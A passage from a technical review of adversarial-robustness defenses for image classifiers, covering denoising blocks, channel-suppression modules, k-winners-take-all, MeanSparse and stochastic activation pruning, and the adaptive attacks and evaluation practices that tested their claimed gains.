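| Untargeted, epsilon 4, retrained networks | 39.7% | 38.9% | −0.8 |

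The first three rows come from Xie and colleagues and the last two from Qin and colleagues. Under untargeted attack at epsilon 16, both networks lost nearly all their robustness, and the difference between them was 12 images in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Qin and colleagues suspected that a limit of 16 is too large, because some of their altered images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes.

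The test at epsilon 4 is more informative because both networks kept close to 40% accuracy, high enough for a difference to show. The network with the blocks scored slightly lower. With 1,000 images, this test could miss a true gain of a point or two. A gain as large as the 3.4 points in the random-target test is less likely, though the networks in the last row were trained differently from the originals and used a different activation function.

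*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), an independent study, attacked eight ImageNet models with untargeted white-box attacks at many values of epsilon. The released denoising model was clearly the most robust. The others were an ordinary network, two defenses that compress or coarsen the image, two that randomize it (one of them a certified defense), adversarial logit pairing and an older form of adversarial training. None was a PGD-trained ResNet without the denoising blocks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the blocks from that of the training. The paper itself credits the result to PGD-based adversarial training.

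Both studies predate AutoAttack. A decisive test would run AutoAttack on several thousand images against the published pair of networks, at an epsilon where the baseline keeps a reasonable share of its accuracy. Until then, the evidence best supports a real gain of about three points against random-target and black-box attacks. No gain has shown up against an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

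### Does feature denoising hide the gradient?

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) proposes a defense against query attacks. Its review of earlier work groups feature denoising with weight noise and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Fu, Guo and Luo write that such methods "often rely on gradient obfuscation and fail under adaptive attacks", citing Athalye and colleagues (2018).

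That study cannot support the claim for feature denoising, because it appeared before Xie and colleagues' paper, which cites it. Its targets were papers accepted at ICLR 2018, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also describes them that way. All three examples that Fu and colleagues name are later than the study.

The direct evidence is mostly against gradient masking. The block has no rounding, randomness or long loop, and Xie and colleagues' attacks followed the gradient through it. PGD was the strongest white-box attack they tried, ahead of one-step FGSM and two iterated variants. Most importantly, Qin and colleagues' untargeted gradient attack cut the denoising network's accuracy to 7.5%, which it could not have done if the gradient were useless. The earlier random-target figures were too high because the attack had to reach a randomly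 chosen class instead of any wrong class, and this inflated the baseline's figure just as much.

### Suppressing channels: CAS and CIFS

A module can also turn whole channels up or down instead of averaging over positions. (Sparsifying features around their mean is related, but it depends on a threshold and belongs with the thresholding activations.) Bai and colleagues proposed channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) in 2021 after noticing that adversarial images activate a network's channels more evenly than clean images do, and that adversarial training only partly corrects this.

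CAS attaches an auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer, to an intermediate layer of the network. The classifier predicts the image's class from the average of each channel. CAS then multiplies each channel by its classifier weight for the predicted class, which shrinks channels that matter little to the prediction before passing them to the rest of the network. During training, CAS uses the true label instead of the predicted class.

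Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a more elaborate version, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS). In the last layer of a ResNet-18, each of 512 channels has a weight for each class. They found that even after adversarial training, adversarial images still over-activated about 150 channels that count against the true class. CIFS handles this in three steps.

First, a small probe network makes a provisional prediction from the features z. Second, CIFS measures how much each channel contributes to the probe's k highest class scores, by taking the gradient

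$$g = \nabla_{\delta} \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i(z + \delta)\,\Big|_{\delta = 0}$$

where p_i is the probe's score for class i and δ adds the same amount to every position in a channel. Third, it converts these relevances into non-negative multipliers. The best conversion in their tests was the softmax,

$$m_c = \frac{e^{g_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}$$

which gives the most relevant channels large multipliers and the others values near zero. T is a constant that they set to 1. Yan and colleagues could have used the rest of the network in place of a probe, but training would then have involved derivatives of derivatives, which tend to make it unstable.

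The probe also gives an attacker a second target. If the attacker fools it, the module picks the wrong channels and the rest of the network has to work with them. Yan and colleagues therefore attacked a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$\ell_\beta = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\ell(p, y) + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{l \in I} \ell(p^l, y)$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, p is the final prediction, p^l is the prediction of the probe at layer l, and I is the set of layers that have a probe. With β = 0 the attack ignores the probes, and with β infinite it attacks nothing else. CAS's proposers had used the same β for the attack as for training. Yan and colleagues tried seven values and kept the one that did the most damage to each network.

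Attacking the auxiliary classifiers as well as the final output reversed the result for CAS. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 44.7% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The same network with CAS kept 43.2%, although its clean accuracy was two points higher. CAS improved robustness under most values of β, the weight the attack gives to the auxiliary classifiers, but failed when the attack targeted only those classifiers. Attacking only the final output would not have revealed this failure. With CIFS the network kept 48.7%, a gain of 4.0 points over the plain network. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy was 45.8% for the plain network, 43.8% with CAS and 47.5% with CIFS.

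The choice of epoch makes the gain for CIFS less convincing. Adversarially trained networks often overfit late in training, so their robust accuracy on new images falls while the training loss keeps improving. Yan and colleagues reported accuracy after the last of 120 epochs, when the plain ResNet-18 had 46.6% under 20-step PGD, down from 50.6% around epoch 75. CIFS finished at 51.2% and hardly declined from its peak. Against the plain network's best epoch, the gain shrinks from 4.6 points to roughly 0.6, or a little more if CIFS's best epoch was slightly better than its last. CIFS does seem to reduce overfitting, but stopping training early does too, without an added module.

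The gain also depends on k, the number of the probe's top classes that CIFS uses. With only the top class, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 47.2%, barely more than the baseline. With the top two, it was 51.2%. When the attack targeted the probe alone, the probe was right on 48.7% of images and the final prediction on 55.0%, so the network recovered from a wrong probe in about 6% of cases. This makes sense because, after 20-step PGD on the plain network, the true class ranked first for 46.6% of images but in the top two for 71.7%, so using two classes usually keeps the right channels active.

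But Yan and colleagues also considered it an advantage that the attacker now has to search for a suitable loss. A harder attack to design doesn't show whether the adversarial examples are gone or only harder to find.

### Separating and recalibrating features

Kim and colleagues started from an objection to suppression, which is that the features it discards may still contain useful information. Their module, feature separation and recalibration (FSR, 2023), splits the features instead. A small network learns a mask m that marks each activation as robust (near 1) or non-robust (near 0), and a second small network computes a correction R for the non-robust part. The output is

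$$\tilde z = m \otimes z + (1 - m) \otimes (z + R)$$

where ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. An auxiliary classifier guides both networks during training. It has to predict the true class from the robust part and a likely wrong class from the non-robust part, which teaches the first network where to divide the features. It also has to predict the true class from the corrected part, which teaches the second network what to repair. FSR adds about 1.3 million parameters to a ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million, so here too a fair baseline would be somewhat larger than the plain network.

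### PGD gains beside AutoAttack gains

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested all three modules against the same adversarially trained baselines, with both PGD and AutoAttack. They were promoting a rival module, A3, so they had no interest in making the others look good, but they used the official code and recommended settings for each. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255:

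| Module | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gain under PGD | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% | | |
| CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| FSR | 82.8% | 51.5% | 45.9% | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% | +9.5 | +3.0 |

CAS and CIFS beat the baseline under PGD but fell below it under AutoAttack, and both lost clean accuracy. The CAS result agrees with that of Yan and colleagues, who exposed the weakness by aiming PGD at the auxiliary classifiers instead of using AutoAttack. The two studies disagree on CIFS. The strongest attack in Yan and colleagues' main comparison was a 100-step PGD with a choice of seven losses, and AutoAttack may have found adversarial examples that PGD missed with all seven. AutoAttack may not be the strongest attack on these modules either, since it never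 targets their auxiliary classifiers or probes.

The comparison covers 18 settings, which combine two network sizes, three datasets (CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet) and three kinds of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS scored 0.5 to 2.1 points below the plain network in every setting. FSR beat the plain network in 14 settings and lost in four, with results from 1.6 points better to 1.8 points worse and an average gain of 0.2. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so sampling error alone is about half a point on each accuracy figure, and training the same network again can shift the result further. FSR's gain on the small CIFAR-10 network may well be real, but the other settings give little reason to expect a gain elsewhere.

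A3 has the largest gains in the table and the most suspicious pattern. It rescales each channel by a factor that depends on a learned mask and on the sizes of the activations. During training, it also makes a deliberately worse copy of the features by scaling them up, and two extra loss terms push the normal copy away from the worse one. Gonçalves and colleagues made the mask differentiable to avoid gradient masking, but a differentiable module can still mask gradients, as the smooth denoising front end did in Boytsov and colleagues' experiments.

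They also ran a useful control, in which they trained the ResNet-18 with A3 and then replaced the module with the identity function at test time:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.7% | 47.3% |

Switching the module on raises accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack. It adds 0.7 points under C&W, a gradient attack that compares class scores instead of using the cross-entropy loss. Most likely, the module mainly weakens attacks that use the cross-entropy loss. The 2.4-point gain that remains under AutoAttack with the module off must come from the extra loss terms used in training.

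A control like Xie and colleagues' null block would also suit CAS, CIFS and FSR, whose auxiliary classifiers add a loss during training. An evaluator could keep the auxiliary classifier and its loss but fix every channel multiplier at 1 (or, for FSR, set the correction to zero), and train that network in the same way. Any gain of the full module over this network under AutoAttack would then come from the selection itself.

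## Checking activations with broken gradients: k-winners-take-all and thresholding

Denoising blocks and channel selection leave the network's gradient largely usable, so researchers disagree about them over a few points of accuracy. The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) breaks the gradient on purpose. In its original evaluation, k-WTA beat an equally trained network in every white-box comparison on the standard benchmarks, but the gain disappeared once other researchers wrote an attack for it.

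### How k-winners-take-all works

An activation function is the simple nonlinear operation that a network applies to the numbers each layer produces. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and passes the rest on. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest values in the whole layer:

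$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a convolutional layer, y is a single list of the values in every channel at every position. Layers differ in size, so the designer fixes the sparsity ratio γ, the share of values to keep, and sets k = ⌊γN⌋ for a layer of N values. For example, an early layer of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 produces 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 values, and keeps 6,553 of them when γ = 0.1.

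The rest of the network stays the same, and k-WTA takes about as much computation as ReLU. Training slows down at ratios of about 0.2 and below, so for ordinary training Xiao and colleagues started at 0.2 and lowered the ratio by 0.005 every two epochs until it reached 0.1.

For example, suppose k = 1, a layer produces the values 3.00 and 2.99, and the next layer multiplies them by 5 and −5 and adds the results. K-winners-take-all keeps only the first value, so the output is 5 × 3.00 = 15.0. If the second value rises to 3.01, only that value is kept, and the output is −5 × 3.01 = −15.05. A change of 0.02 in one value has moved the output by 30.05. With ReLU, both values would pass, and the same change would move the output from 0.05 to −0.05.

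In general, when unit j displaces unit i among the winners, the two have almost the same value x*, and the next layer's input jumps by

$$(W_j - W_i)\,x^*$$

where W_i holds the weights that the next layer applies to unit i. A smaller γ raises the value needed to win, so it makes the jumps larger.

The gradient accounts only for the current set of winners. At the example's starting point it is (5, 0), so it predicts that raising the second value will have no effect.

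### Why its designers expected attacks to fail and training to work

Xiao and colleagues thought that adversarial examples might be impossible to eliminate, so they tried to make them "evasive" instead. They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken many defenses that hide the gradient, but thought k-WTA was different because its jumps occur almost everywhere. BPDA would need a smooth substitute for k-WTA in every layer, and they expected the substitutes' errors to build up until the estimated gradient was useless.

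Their case rests on two theorems, one about changes to the input and one about changes to the weights. The first covers a single layer with random weights and no bias. If the layer is wide enough then, with near certainty, every input that differs enough in direction from a given input x has a different set of winners. (Scaling x up or down leaves the winners unchanged, so only changes in direction count.) The width l has to satisfy

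$$l \ge C \cdot A \log A, \qquad A = \frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

where m is the number of input values, C is an unspecified constant, and β is the smallest change the theorem covers, as a squared fraction of the length of x. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that is sure to alter the winners.

Networks used in practice are far from meeting this condition. A CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072 values and a length of roughly 30. Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves it about 1.7, so β is about 0.003. With γ = 0.1, the theorem requires a layer of more than 100 million units, before multiplying by C, and the ResNet-18 layer above has 65,536. Better evidence for dense jumps comes from Xiao and colleagues, who plotted the loss around test images and found it jagged for k-WTA networks and smooth for ReLU networks.

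The second theorem explains why training still works. In a wide enough layer with random weights, different training images have separate sets of winners, so training can adjust the weights for one image without disturbing the others. But the proof holds k fixed while the layer grows, so the sparsity ratio shrinks toward zero. With γ = 0.1, at most ten images can have separate winners, because each set takes up a tenth of the layer. Xiao and colleagues accept that the sets overlap somewhat in practice, but argue that a weight update changes the winners for only a few images and that the resulting jumps hardly affect a loss summed over the whole training set. The loss they recorded during training was mostly smooth.

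Neither theorem proves that adversarial examples are absent. The first is about which units win, and it implies that the gradient at an image becomes inaccurate a short distance away, but it doesn't limit how many nearby images the network misclassifies. Frequent large jumps may even create more adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this could happen in regions where an ordinary network would be confident and correct.

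### The reported gain

Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at an epsilon of 0.031 (about 8/255). The last row gives the result of the later attack by Tramèr and colleagues at 8/255.

| Attack | ReLU | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 83.5% | 78.9% |
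| PGD, 40 steps | 46.3% | 51.4% |
| PGD with momentum, 20 steps | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| C&W | 43.6% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | 70.4% |
| Transfer from a VGG19 network | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Slope averaged over 20,000 noisy copies | not reported | 0.16% |

Each network's robust accuracy was its lowest accuracy under the white-box attacks. With adversarial training, it was 43.6% for ReLU and 50.7% for k-WTA, though k-WTA's clean accuracy was 4.6 points lower. With ordinary training, robust accuracy was 0% for ReLU and 13.1% for k-WTA. Robust accuracy peaked at a sparsity ratio of about 0.1, and below that both clean and robust accuracy fell sharply.

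Xiao and colleagues also checked for the usual sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones. They transferred adversarial examples to the target from four networks, including an independently trained copy of it. The adversarially trained k-WTA network kept 67.2% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack and 50.7% under the white-box attacks, so they saw no sign of masking.

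Tramèr and colleagues considered this check too weak. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can differ greatly inside, and even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can hardly refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, whether or not it is true. They also had several objections to the white-box tests:

- The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeated random starts.
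- The paper had no plot of accuracy against epsilon, which might have exposed the masking.
- C&W and DeepFool minimize the ℓ2 norm of the change, so they should do much worse than PGD under a per-pixel limit. In many of the tests they came within a few points of it.

The biggest gap was that nobody had tried a query attack. Xiao and colleagues had assumed that query attacks are weaker than gradient-based attacks, which is false when a network's gradient is misleading.

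### The attack that broke it

Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD on the released networks, using 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down without improving reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

They then plotted the gap between the true class's score and the best wrong class's score while moving away from a clean image in a random direction. Within a change of 0.1%, the gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed constant again and jumped again. The PGD attack in the original evaluation moved each pixel by 0.3% of its range at every step, so it would probably cross several plateaus in one step. The gradient on each plateau is correct but contains no information about the next one.

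To solve this, the attack measures the slope over a wider region. At each step, it makes 20,000 random changes to the current image, in pairs that add and subtract the same noise, and averages the results. The noise has a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the allowed change. This is similar to EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness and the network is deterministic.

The small example shows why this helps. If an attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both values and averages the output over many draws, the average falls smoothly by about 0.9 for every 0.01 added to the second value, even though the gradient for that value is zero at the starting point. Averaging smooths the individual jumps into a slope that the attacker can follow.

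The paper is ambiguous about how to compute the slope. The text describes a black-box attack that uses finite differences, which need only values of the loss, but the formula averages the gradients at the noisy copies. The two methods give different slopes for a function with jumps, because no single gradient includes a jump. In the example, averaging the gradients gives a fall of only about 0.02 per 0.01. An evaluator who repeats the attack should therefore try finite differences first.

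After 100 steps, the k-WTA network with ordinary training had 0% accuracy, down from a claimed 13.1%. The adversarially trained network had 0.16%, down from a claim that Tramèr and colleagues quote as 50.0%. The attack needs about two million evaluations per image, compared with 40 for the original PGD. k-WTA therefore makes a direct attack require much more computation, but the claimed accuracy was against an attacker who knows the network, under a threat model with no limit on computing time.

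### Why adversarial training came out worse

In tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU kept about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding k-WTA under the same training procedure reduced this to almost zero.

The training attack was an eight-step PGD that followed the network's own gradient. On a k-WTA network, its steps jump between plateaus almost at random, so, as with the rounded linear score, the training images are much less damaging than the worst ones within epsilon. The reported 50.7% measured resistance to the same kind of attack.

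Training against the attack that works would require 20,000 evaluations for each step that now needs one, which is infeasible for a training set of 50,000 images. An attack that needs fewer evaluations might exist. Tramèr and colleagues left two possibilities as exercises: finding a smooth substitute for k-WTA that makes BPDA work, and transferring examples from a less sparse copy of the network, an approach that had worked against random pruning of activations.

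### Black-box attacks on k-WTA

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether k-WTA and eight other defenses protect a network whose weights are secret. In the simpler attack, the attacker trains a small substitute network on the original training images and makes adversarial examples on it. In the stronger one, the attacker first sends training images to the defended network and trains the substitute on the labels it returns, so that the substitute imitates the defense. The experiments varied the attacker's share of the training set from 1% to 100% and left out adversarial training to isolate the effect of each defense.

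Mahmood and colleagues found that k-WTA performed about the same as an undefended network, or slightly worse, in almost all cases. In the simpler attack on CIFAR-10, the most effective method, PGD with momentum, left 38.4% accuracy on the undefended network and 38.5% on the k-WTA network. The largest gain for k-WTA was 7.0 points, against one-step FGSM. Against C&W, which hardly transferred, k-WTA scored 7.0 points lower than the undefended network, probably because its clean accuracy was 5.3 points lower. Mahmood and colleagues attributed the gap in clean accuracy to the software they used for each network, not necessarily to k-WTA.

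These results conflict with the transfer tests by Xiao and colleagues, who found that k-WTA raised accuracy from 18.9% to 62.6% with ordinary training when the adversarial examples came from a VGG19 network. The two studies used different source and target networks, which strongly affect the success of a transfer attack. Both figures are well above the 0% that Tramèr and colleagues reached by attacking the network directly.

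Mahmood and colleagues did not use attacks that rely on queries alone, because small amounts of randomness can defeat them. That is a sensible reason for some of their nine defenses, but k-WTA has no randomness, and Tramèr and colleagues recommended this kind of attack for it. The study shows that k-WTA adds little protection against attacks that use substitute networks, but it probably understates how vulnerable k-WTA is to an attacker who can query it many times.

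### MeanSparse: removing small deviations after training

A thresholding activation can also discard small values without creating such violent jumps. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add an operator in front of every activation function in a network that has already had adversarial training. For a value a in channel c, the operator computes

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu_c & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu_c| \le \alpha\sigma_c \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

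where μ_c and σ_c are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, and α is one constant for the whole network. (The printed formula compares the output with the mean, evidently by mistake.) For example, if a channel has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, and α is 0.2, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. Values outside that band pass unchanged.

Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean carry the least information about the image because they are the most common. They expect the features that attackers exploit, which adversarial training weakens but does not remove, to appear as small variations around the mean. The operator comes from a training objective that penalizes the number of values that differ from their channel's mean. One step in solving that objective sets small deviations to zero and leaves large ones unchanged, and MeanSparse keeps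 only that step.

Thresholding is a plausible defense because attacks add up many tiny changes, and a threshold can block them. But an attacker who knows the thresholds can target values outside the band or near its edge, where a small change still has an effect.

Amini and colleagues applied the operator to the leading models on RobustBench and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Test | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse | Gain |
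|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel limit | 73.71% | 75.28% | +1.57 |
| CIFAR-100, per-pixel limit | 42.67% | 44.78% | +2.11 |
| ImageNet, per-pixel limit | 59.56% | 62.12% | +2.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit | 84.97% | 87.28% | +2.31 |

Clean accuracy reportedly hardly changed. Both networks have identical weights, so extra parameters, a different training run or a luckier choice of epoch cannot explain the gain. Either the operator makes the network more robust or it makes AutoAttack weaker.

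### Does MeanSparse pass the test that k-WTA failed?

The operator's output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero. This would stall training, because most values lie near the mean. Earlier work on smooth activations, which Amini and colleagues review, found that even the sharp corner in ReLU makes it harder for the attack used in training to find good adversarial examples. They considered widening the band gradually during training, but they could not learn the schedule this requires by gradient descent. Instead they froze the trained weights, computed the means and standard deviations in one pass over the training set, and searched for the α that gave the best robustness while maintaining clean accuracy.

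Because the operator is added after training, it cannot spoil adversarial training the way k-WTA did. But the attacker still gets a zero gradient for every value inside the band. If a wider band makes the attack fail more often, measured robustness rises even when the adversarial examples still exist, and the search for α will favor that band.

Thresholding should mask gradients less than k-WTA does. A value at the edge of the band jumps by at most ασ_c, which is 0.1 in the example above, while a unit that drops out of the winners in k-WTA loses its whole value. Most of the gradient may also pass through. If a channel's values follow a bell curve and α is 0.2, only about 16% of them fall inside the band, whereas k-WTA with γ = 0.1 zeroes 90% of the layer. But small changes to values do not guarantee a useful gradient, since the denoising front end that Boytsov and colleagues studied barely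 altered the image and still defeated PGD.

AutoAttack is a better test of k-WTA than the attacks in the original k-WTA paper, because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient. However, Square Attack uses only 5,000 queries per image, while the attack that broke k-WTA used about two million evaluations. The other three attacks in AutoAttack follow the gradient, and none of the four adapts to k-WTA.

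Adversarial examples transferred from the network without the operator would be a stronger test, because both networks have the same weights. BPDA should also work well with the identity function as the substitute, since the operator never changes a value by more than ασ_c. The averaging attack from k-WTA would be a useful third test.

The CIFAR-10 gain of 1.57 points is 157 of the 10,000 test images, so an adaptive attack would only need to break that many more to erase it. The AutoAttack figures alone don't establish that MeanSparse makes a network more robust.

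## Checking random activations: stochastic activation pruning

K-winners-take-all and MeanSparse discard activations by a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the rule can predict which ones will be discarded. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) discards them at random and chooses again on every pass through the network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, took the idea from game theory, where the best strategy for both sides is generally random when one side's gain is the other's loss.

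### How SAP works

The designer adds SAP after each activation function of a trained network, with no further training. Suppose a layer produces m values h_1 to h_m. SAP makes r random draws from these units, with replacement, and picks large values more often. It keeps every unit that it drew at least once and sets the others to zero:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^{r}, \qquad \hat h_j = \begin{cases} h_j / q_j & \text{if unit } j \text{ was drawn} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

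Here p_j is the chance of picking unit j on a single draw. Each draw misses the unit with probability 1 − p_j, so q_j is the chance that at least one draw picks it and it survives. Dividing a surviving unit's value by q_j makes up for the passes in which it is dropped, so its average over many passes equals its original value.

For example, if a layer has the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and r = 4, its units survive with probabilities of 87%, 76%, 59% and 34%. SAP scales the survivors up to about 4.6, 3.9, 3.4 and 2.9.

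Using many draws keeps almost every unit, so the network is hardly random, but using too few lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Dhillon and colleagues got the best results with as many draws as units (r = m). A unit whose activation is of average magnitude then survives about 63% of the time. The network averages its predictions over many passes.

### The warning in the original results

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a ResNet-20 trained normally on CIFAR-10. Most of their tests used one-step FGSM, but they also ran an iterated attack that moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and averaged the gradient over ten draws. Epsilon is in brightness levels.

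| Epsilon | Unpruned network | SAP, attacked through its own gradient | SAP, attacked with examples from the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At epsilon 4, the transfer attack reduced accuracy far more than the white-box attack did, which is the classic sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the difference and correctly explained that iterated attacks on SAP are noisier and need more computation. They still concluded that SAP makes networks robust, although a noisy attack is a reason to distrust the 76.7%. The attack also used only four steps at epsilon 4.

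"Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" also combines SAP with adversarial training and compares the combination with a matched baseline. The two performed about equally at small epsilons, but the combination was almost 8 points more accurate at epsilons of 16 and 32. These figures come from FGSM with averaged gradients, so they have the same weakness as the other tests.

### An attack on the wrong network

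The 2018 EOT attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced SAP's accuracy to 0% at epsilon 0.031. Dhillon, the designer of SAP, and Carlini, one of the attackers, later explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) that the attack had targeted a faulty copy of the defense. Carlini had written the copy and took sole responsibility for the error.

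The copy made each prediction from a single pass instead of averaging several. A single pass is less accurate, so the attackers had to double the number of draws per layer to reach SAP's published clean accuracy of about 83%. A unit of average size then survived pruning about 86% of the time instead of 63%, which left much less randomness to overcome. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for a different setting should have revealed the mistake. They found it only because both teams had released their code.

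They then built the defense correctly, with r = m and predictions averaged over 100 passes, and ran the old attack again. Even after more than 10,000 steps at epsilon 0.031, fewer than half the images reached the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

Next they tried a transfer attack, making adversarial examples on the unpruned network and running them through the pruned one, which classified 70% as the attacker's chosen class. This attack ignored the defense, yet it succeeded more often than the one that followed the defense's gradient, as in the original paper's results.

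SAP is designed to give roughly the same output as the unpruned network, so the unpruned network's gradient should be a good substitute for SAP's. To fix the attack, Dhillon and Carlini ran the pruned network forward but computed the gradient as if nothing had been pruned, which is a form of BPDA. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. They add that BPDA often weakens attacks and happened to help here.

So Athalye and colleagues were right that SAP adds no robustness to an ordinary network, although their evidence was wrong. The erratum doesn't cover SAP combined with adversarial training. The obvious test is to run the repaired attack on an adversarially trained network with and without SAP.

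### What an attacker gains by trying again

Randomness at test time also gives the attacker a new option, which is to submit the same image again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor. If a network labels an image correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it is right N times in a row with probability

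$$p^N$$

Suppose the network has probability p = 0.9 of classifying a given image correctly on each try. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the network fails at least once with probability of about 65%. If the designer fixes the random numbers in advance, the network always gives the same answer for that image, so resubmitting it doesn't help. Averaged over many images, the fixed network is as accurate on the first try as the random one.

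How much an attacker gains by retrying against a randomly pruned network depends on the threat model. Someone trying to get one banned picture past an upload filter needs only one mistake and may be able to try many times with little effort, but retrying is no help to an attacker who has a single chance.

The scoring rule for an attack should match. Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabeled the image in all ten tries, which favors the defender. An image that the network gets wrong 90% of the time would still count as robust 65% of the time.

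Averaging or voting over many passes removes most of this weakness. If each pass is right 90% of the time, a majority vote over 100 passes is practically never wrong. But the vote also makes the network nearly deterministic, so the attacker faces almost no randomness. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a random clean-up step for images, puts this formally. The average output over all possible draws,

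$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\,[f(T(x))]$$

where T is the random step and f the classifier, is a deterministic function of the image. An evaluator should attack F, using enough draws to approximate it before declaring an attack successful. Evaluators typically use between 10 and 30, which may be too few.

Fixing the random numbers also lets the evaluator run brute-force checks. Lucas and colleagues searched small slices of the space around each image on a regular grid and compared the results with PGD. On k-WTA, which is already deterministic, PGD with one random start found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid found 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%.

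Randomness still hampers query attacks, as Gao concedes in slides despite concluding that random changes to the input are not a promising defense.

### Why the protection fades as accuracy recovers

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind those slides, explains why. Attackers can break many random defenses without EOT. Gao and colleagues repeated several published attacks with one random draw per step instead of 10 to 1,000, usually with smaller steps, and the attacks still broke the defenses on 96% to 100% of images. Each PGD step uses a new draw, so a long run of small steps already averages over the randomness. The same approach worked on k-WTA, where 40,000 tiny steps broke the defense on 98.4% of images without averaging over noisy copies.

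They also list SAP, with a 100% success rate. But they used Athalye and colleagues' setting and code, so this result is probably for the faulty copy.

More randomness in a defense usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and designers recover it by training the network on randomly altered images or by voting across several random runs. Gao and colleagues argue that these methods also remove the protection, because a network unaffected by the random changes behaves as if they weren't there.

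Gao and colleagues illustrate the point with a one-dimensional problem. Inputs from one class are centered at −1 and those from the other at +1, both with standard deviation 1. The attacker can shift any input by 1. The classifier uses the sign of the input to predict its class, and the defense adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | All inputs that survive the attack |
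|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, decision boundary refitted | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, refitted, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The middle columns are their results, which they interpret as a trade-off in which noise first increases robustness and then reduces it. The last column, the product of the other two, is the usual robust accuracy, measured over all inputs, and it stays constant. In this example, the noise only shrinks the set of inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack, so the inputs that survive the attack make up a larger share of that set. The last column would vary with a different attack strength, but the example shows why an evaluator should report robust accuracy over all test images.

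SAP's rescaling keeps the network's average behavior close to the original, which preserves most of the clean accuracy but also makes the unpruned network so useful to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their own attacks that defenses rarely benefit from randomness unless they include it for a principled reason.

### Randomized smoothing: noise with a proof

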